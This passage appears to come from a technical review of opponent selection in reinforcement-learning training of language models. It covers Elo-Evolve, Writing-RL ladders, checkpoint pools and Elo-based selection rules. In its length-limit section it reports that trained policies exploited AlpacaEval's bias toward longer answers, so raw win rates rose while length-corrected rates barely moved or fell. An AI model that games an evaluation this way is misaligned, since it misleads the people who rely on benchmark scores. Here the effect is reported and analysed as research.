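Saturation would have made this worse. A policy rated 2,400 wins about 91 per cent of comparisons against an opponent rated 2,000. Nearly half of all groups of eight would then contain only wins, and the judge's mistakes would matter more in the remaining groups. The pool had no stronger opponent. At $T = 200$, about a fifth of comparisons still used the other two models, but the policy could presumably beat those easily too.

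The judge may have made many mistakes. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues had it compare pieces of creative writing that experts had rated from 1 to 5. It picked the better piece in 55 per cent of comparisons when the ratings differed by one point, and in only 56 per cent when they differed by four. They still conclude that comparison is 4.5 times less noisy than scoring, because the same model's scores for individual pieces barely tracked the experts' ratings. They calculate that figure by dividing by the slope of the relation between the two sets of ratings, which was 0.028. A slope so close to zero makes the ratio very unreliable.

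Rescoring the saved checkpoints with a different judge, against the stored answers of both the 14B model and Qwen3-8B, would help determine what went wrong.

### Ratings that start as guesses

The pseudocode updates only the policy's rating. The opponents keep the ratings the researchers gave them based on size and estimated ability, and those guesses were probably too far apart.

At $T = 20$, the policy played the 14B model until about step 500, switched to the 32B model, and had moved past it by step 600. The switches happen when the policy's rating reaches 1,550 and 1,850, halfway between the ratings of neighbouring opponents. If the 32B model's answers really were 300 points harder to beat than the 14B model's, the policy would win 30 per cent of comparisons with them at 1,550 and would need to win more than 70 per cent to pass 1,850. The policy is unlikely to have improved that much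 in 100 steps, after taking 500 to gain its first 200 points. More likely, the 32B model's answers were not much harder to beat than the 14B model's.

Bad guesses also make the final ratings misleading. Suppose a policy beats each of the three opponents 80 per cent of the time. Its rating settles at about 2,240 if it plays only Qwen3-8B, but at about 2,040 if it plays all three equally often. Elo-Evolve treats final ratings of 2,400 at $T = 20$ and 2,000 at $T = 2000$ as evidence that close matching speeds up learning, but some, perhaps most, of that difference could come from how often each policy played each opponent. A developer could avoid this problem by comparing the opponents' stored answers with one another before training, then fitting the opponents' ratings to the results.

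Even accurate ratings match the policy to an opponent only on average. A policy might always beat the 32B model on half the prompts and always lose on the other half. The two would have equal ratings, yet all the responses within each group would receive the same reward.

### The opponent as a limit on length

Zhao and colleagues give a response zero reward if it is more than 300 words longer than the opponent's answer, regardless of the judge's verdict. The opponent therefore determines how long a response may be as well as how good it has to be. The policy can write up to 450 words against a 150-word answer and up to 900 against a 600-word answer.

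The rule did not stop the trained model from exploiting the benchmark's bias toward longer answers. Training against the pool raised the raw win rate by 17.8 points but the length-corrected win rate by only 4.4. Training against the Llama opponent raised the raw win rate by 14.5 points but lowered the length-corrected win rate by 1.7.

The limit also makes the comparison between opponents harder to interpret. The 1.5B model looks like a poor opponent on raw win rate, but at steps 100 and 300 the policy trained against it had corrected win rates of 37.2 and 37.5 per cent, higher than the policies trained against the pool or any of its members. Perhaps the small model wrote short answers and so imposed a tighter limit. The paper doesn't report answer lengths, which would show whether this is true.

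When opponents are drawn from a pool, the length limit for the same prompt changes with the opponent. The policy isn't shown which opponent was drawn, so a 600-word response may win on one pass through the data and get zero on the next. Once the policy beats an opponent easily, the limit can also become the only source of differences in reward. If all eight responses would win but two are too long, only length separates them, and the update trains the policy to write shorter responses. That could have contributed to the fall at $T = 20$, since shorter answers tend to lower a raw AlpacaEval score. Setting the limit from one fixed answer per prompt would make it independent of the opponent's strength.

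### A ladder for each prompt

In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) match opponents to the policy separately for each prompt. They collected answers to each writing task from the starting policy and four stronger models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and had a judge rank the answers. The lowest-ranked answer is the first opponent. When the policy beats it, the next one up becomes the opponent for that prompt. A win earns a reward of 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0. The judge always reads the policy's response second, a deliberate disadvantage because such judges tend to favour the first answer.

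They also tested fixed anchors of different strengths on a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Fixed anchor | WritingBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 83.7 |
| Starting policy's answer | 86.8 |
| Qwen-Plus's answer | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1's answer | 86.2 |
| Best available answer to each prompt | 82.5 |

Always using the best answer as the anchor left the model worse than before training. Lei and colleagues attribute this to a lack of wins early on. They also say that using the starting policy's answers saturated the reward quickly, but that run's final score was only 0.2 below the best. In a run of this length, an anchor that was too strong therefore hurt the model far more than one that began level with the policy. The 1.5B opponent in *Elo-Evolve* was a different case because it was probably much weaker than the policy from the first step.

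The ladder averaged 84.5 across three writing benchmarks, compared with 83.8 for a fixed two-stage schedule and 83.4 for no schedule. The standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.5 appear to come from repeated evaluations of one trained model, so they don't include variation between training runs. On WritingBench alone, the ladder scored 87.2, almost the same as with the fixed Qwen-Plus answers, though that run may have used fewer prompts. As in *Elo-Evolve*, adapting the opponent did about as well as picking a good fixed one.

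A single win moves the policy up the ladder to a stronger anchor, and it never moves back down. This is safer than making the policy's own winning answer the anchor, because a mistaken verdict can bring in a stronger answer too early but never a worse one. The policy could still climb too fast with large groups. If one win among eight responses were enough, a policy whose responses each had a 30 per cent chance of beating the anchor would move up on 94 per cent of passes. Requiring most of the group to win would keep the anchor closer to the policy's level.

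### Pools of old checkpoints

Language-model developers have also used their models' own past versions, but mostly not as opponents in the sense of a league.

In the practical algorithm from *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, the judge compares two answers from the current policy. The paper describes its past policies as a population of opponents, but they enter the loss only as the baseline from which the new policy's log-probabilities should move. This makes them closer to a KL target than to opponents.

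With Gemma-2-9B and three rounds of training, using one past policy gave a length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 54.3 per cent, two gave 57.3 and three gave 57.4. A fairer comparison is with iterative Nash policy optimization (INPO), which already uses both the current policy and the starting model. With GPT-5-mini as the evaluator, INPO averaged 56.2 over three runs and the multiplayer method averaged 57.2. With GPT-4.1, the averages were 47.8 and 49.2. The gain is consistent but small, and the researchers' search over several weights for the past policies may have contributed to it.

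Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, do use answers from old checkpoints. In each round, the three most recent versions of the model answer prompts from a fine-tuning dataset, and the model learns to prefer the dataset's own answers to theirs. The dataset's answer always counts as better, so there is no judge. Answers from the previous two rounds are already saved, so only the newest checkpoint has to generate any. The method outperformed the earlier SPIN, which uses only the latest checkpoint, but it also trains on up to three times as many pairs per round and adds two new weighting schemes, so the result is weak evidence that older opponents help.

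### Which opponent to draw

*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (2026) compares selection rules more directly. It trains a pool of eight language models by having them duel, and reports accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems. A single model trained without the pool scored 85.7 per cent.

| Rule for choosing opponents | MATH accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Increasingly concentrated on harder opponents | 87.8 |
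| Smallest difference | 87.5 |
| Default schedule, in the opposite direction | 86.5 |
| Largest difference | 86.1 |

The rules rank as one would expect if close matches carry the most information. But only 1.7 points separate the best rule from the worst, and the default ran for a different number of iterations from the other three. About 41 per cent of duels were draws, which limited how much any selection rule could affect the results.

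*PrefPO* (2026), which improves prompts instead of model weights, kept a pool of prompts with Elo ratings and always compared the top two. This did not work noticeably better than picking prompts at random. The result is only loosely comparable to Elo-Evolve, because *PrefPO* picks the strongest candidates rather than the closest match to a learner. *Sparta Alignment* uses ratings to weight judges. Its models duel and judge one another's duels, and a model's judgments count more after it wins. This assumes that models that write better answers also judge better.

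Opponents can be compared without a judge in games that have a definite winner. In *GIFT* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned noughts and crosses by playing against an outside language model. It reached a success rate of 75 per cent when trained against Qwen3-14B and 46 per cent when trained against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The choice of opponent had much less effect on general benchmarks, where some scores rose and others fell.

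*Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) compares an outside opponent with self-play in team games. Qwen3-4B started with a win rate of 56.7 per cent on the training games. Its win rate reached 68.6 per cent after 40 steps of controlling both teams, and 67.5 per cent after 60 steps of controlling one team against Gemma-3-27B, a larger Google model. Self-play therefore did as well early in training, even though the model had not trained against the opponent used in the test.

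A third arrangement did best in longer training. The policy played one seat beside frozen copies of the starting model, with Gemma again as the opponent. Its win rate rose to 81.1 per cent on the training games and 54.4 per cent on games it had not trained on. These runs, including a repeat, finished without collapsing. The researchers attribute the result to the combination of frozen teammates and a fixed, stronger opponent. The frozen teammates probably explain much of it, because the policy that controlled a whole team did worse against the same opponent.
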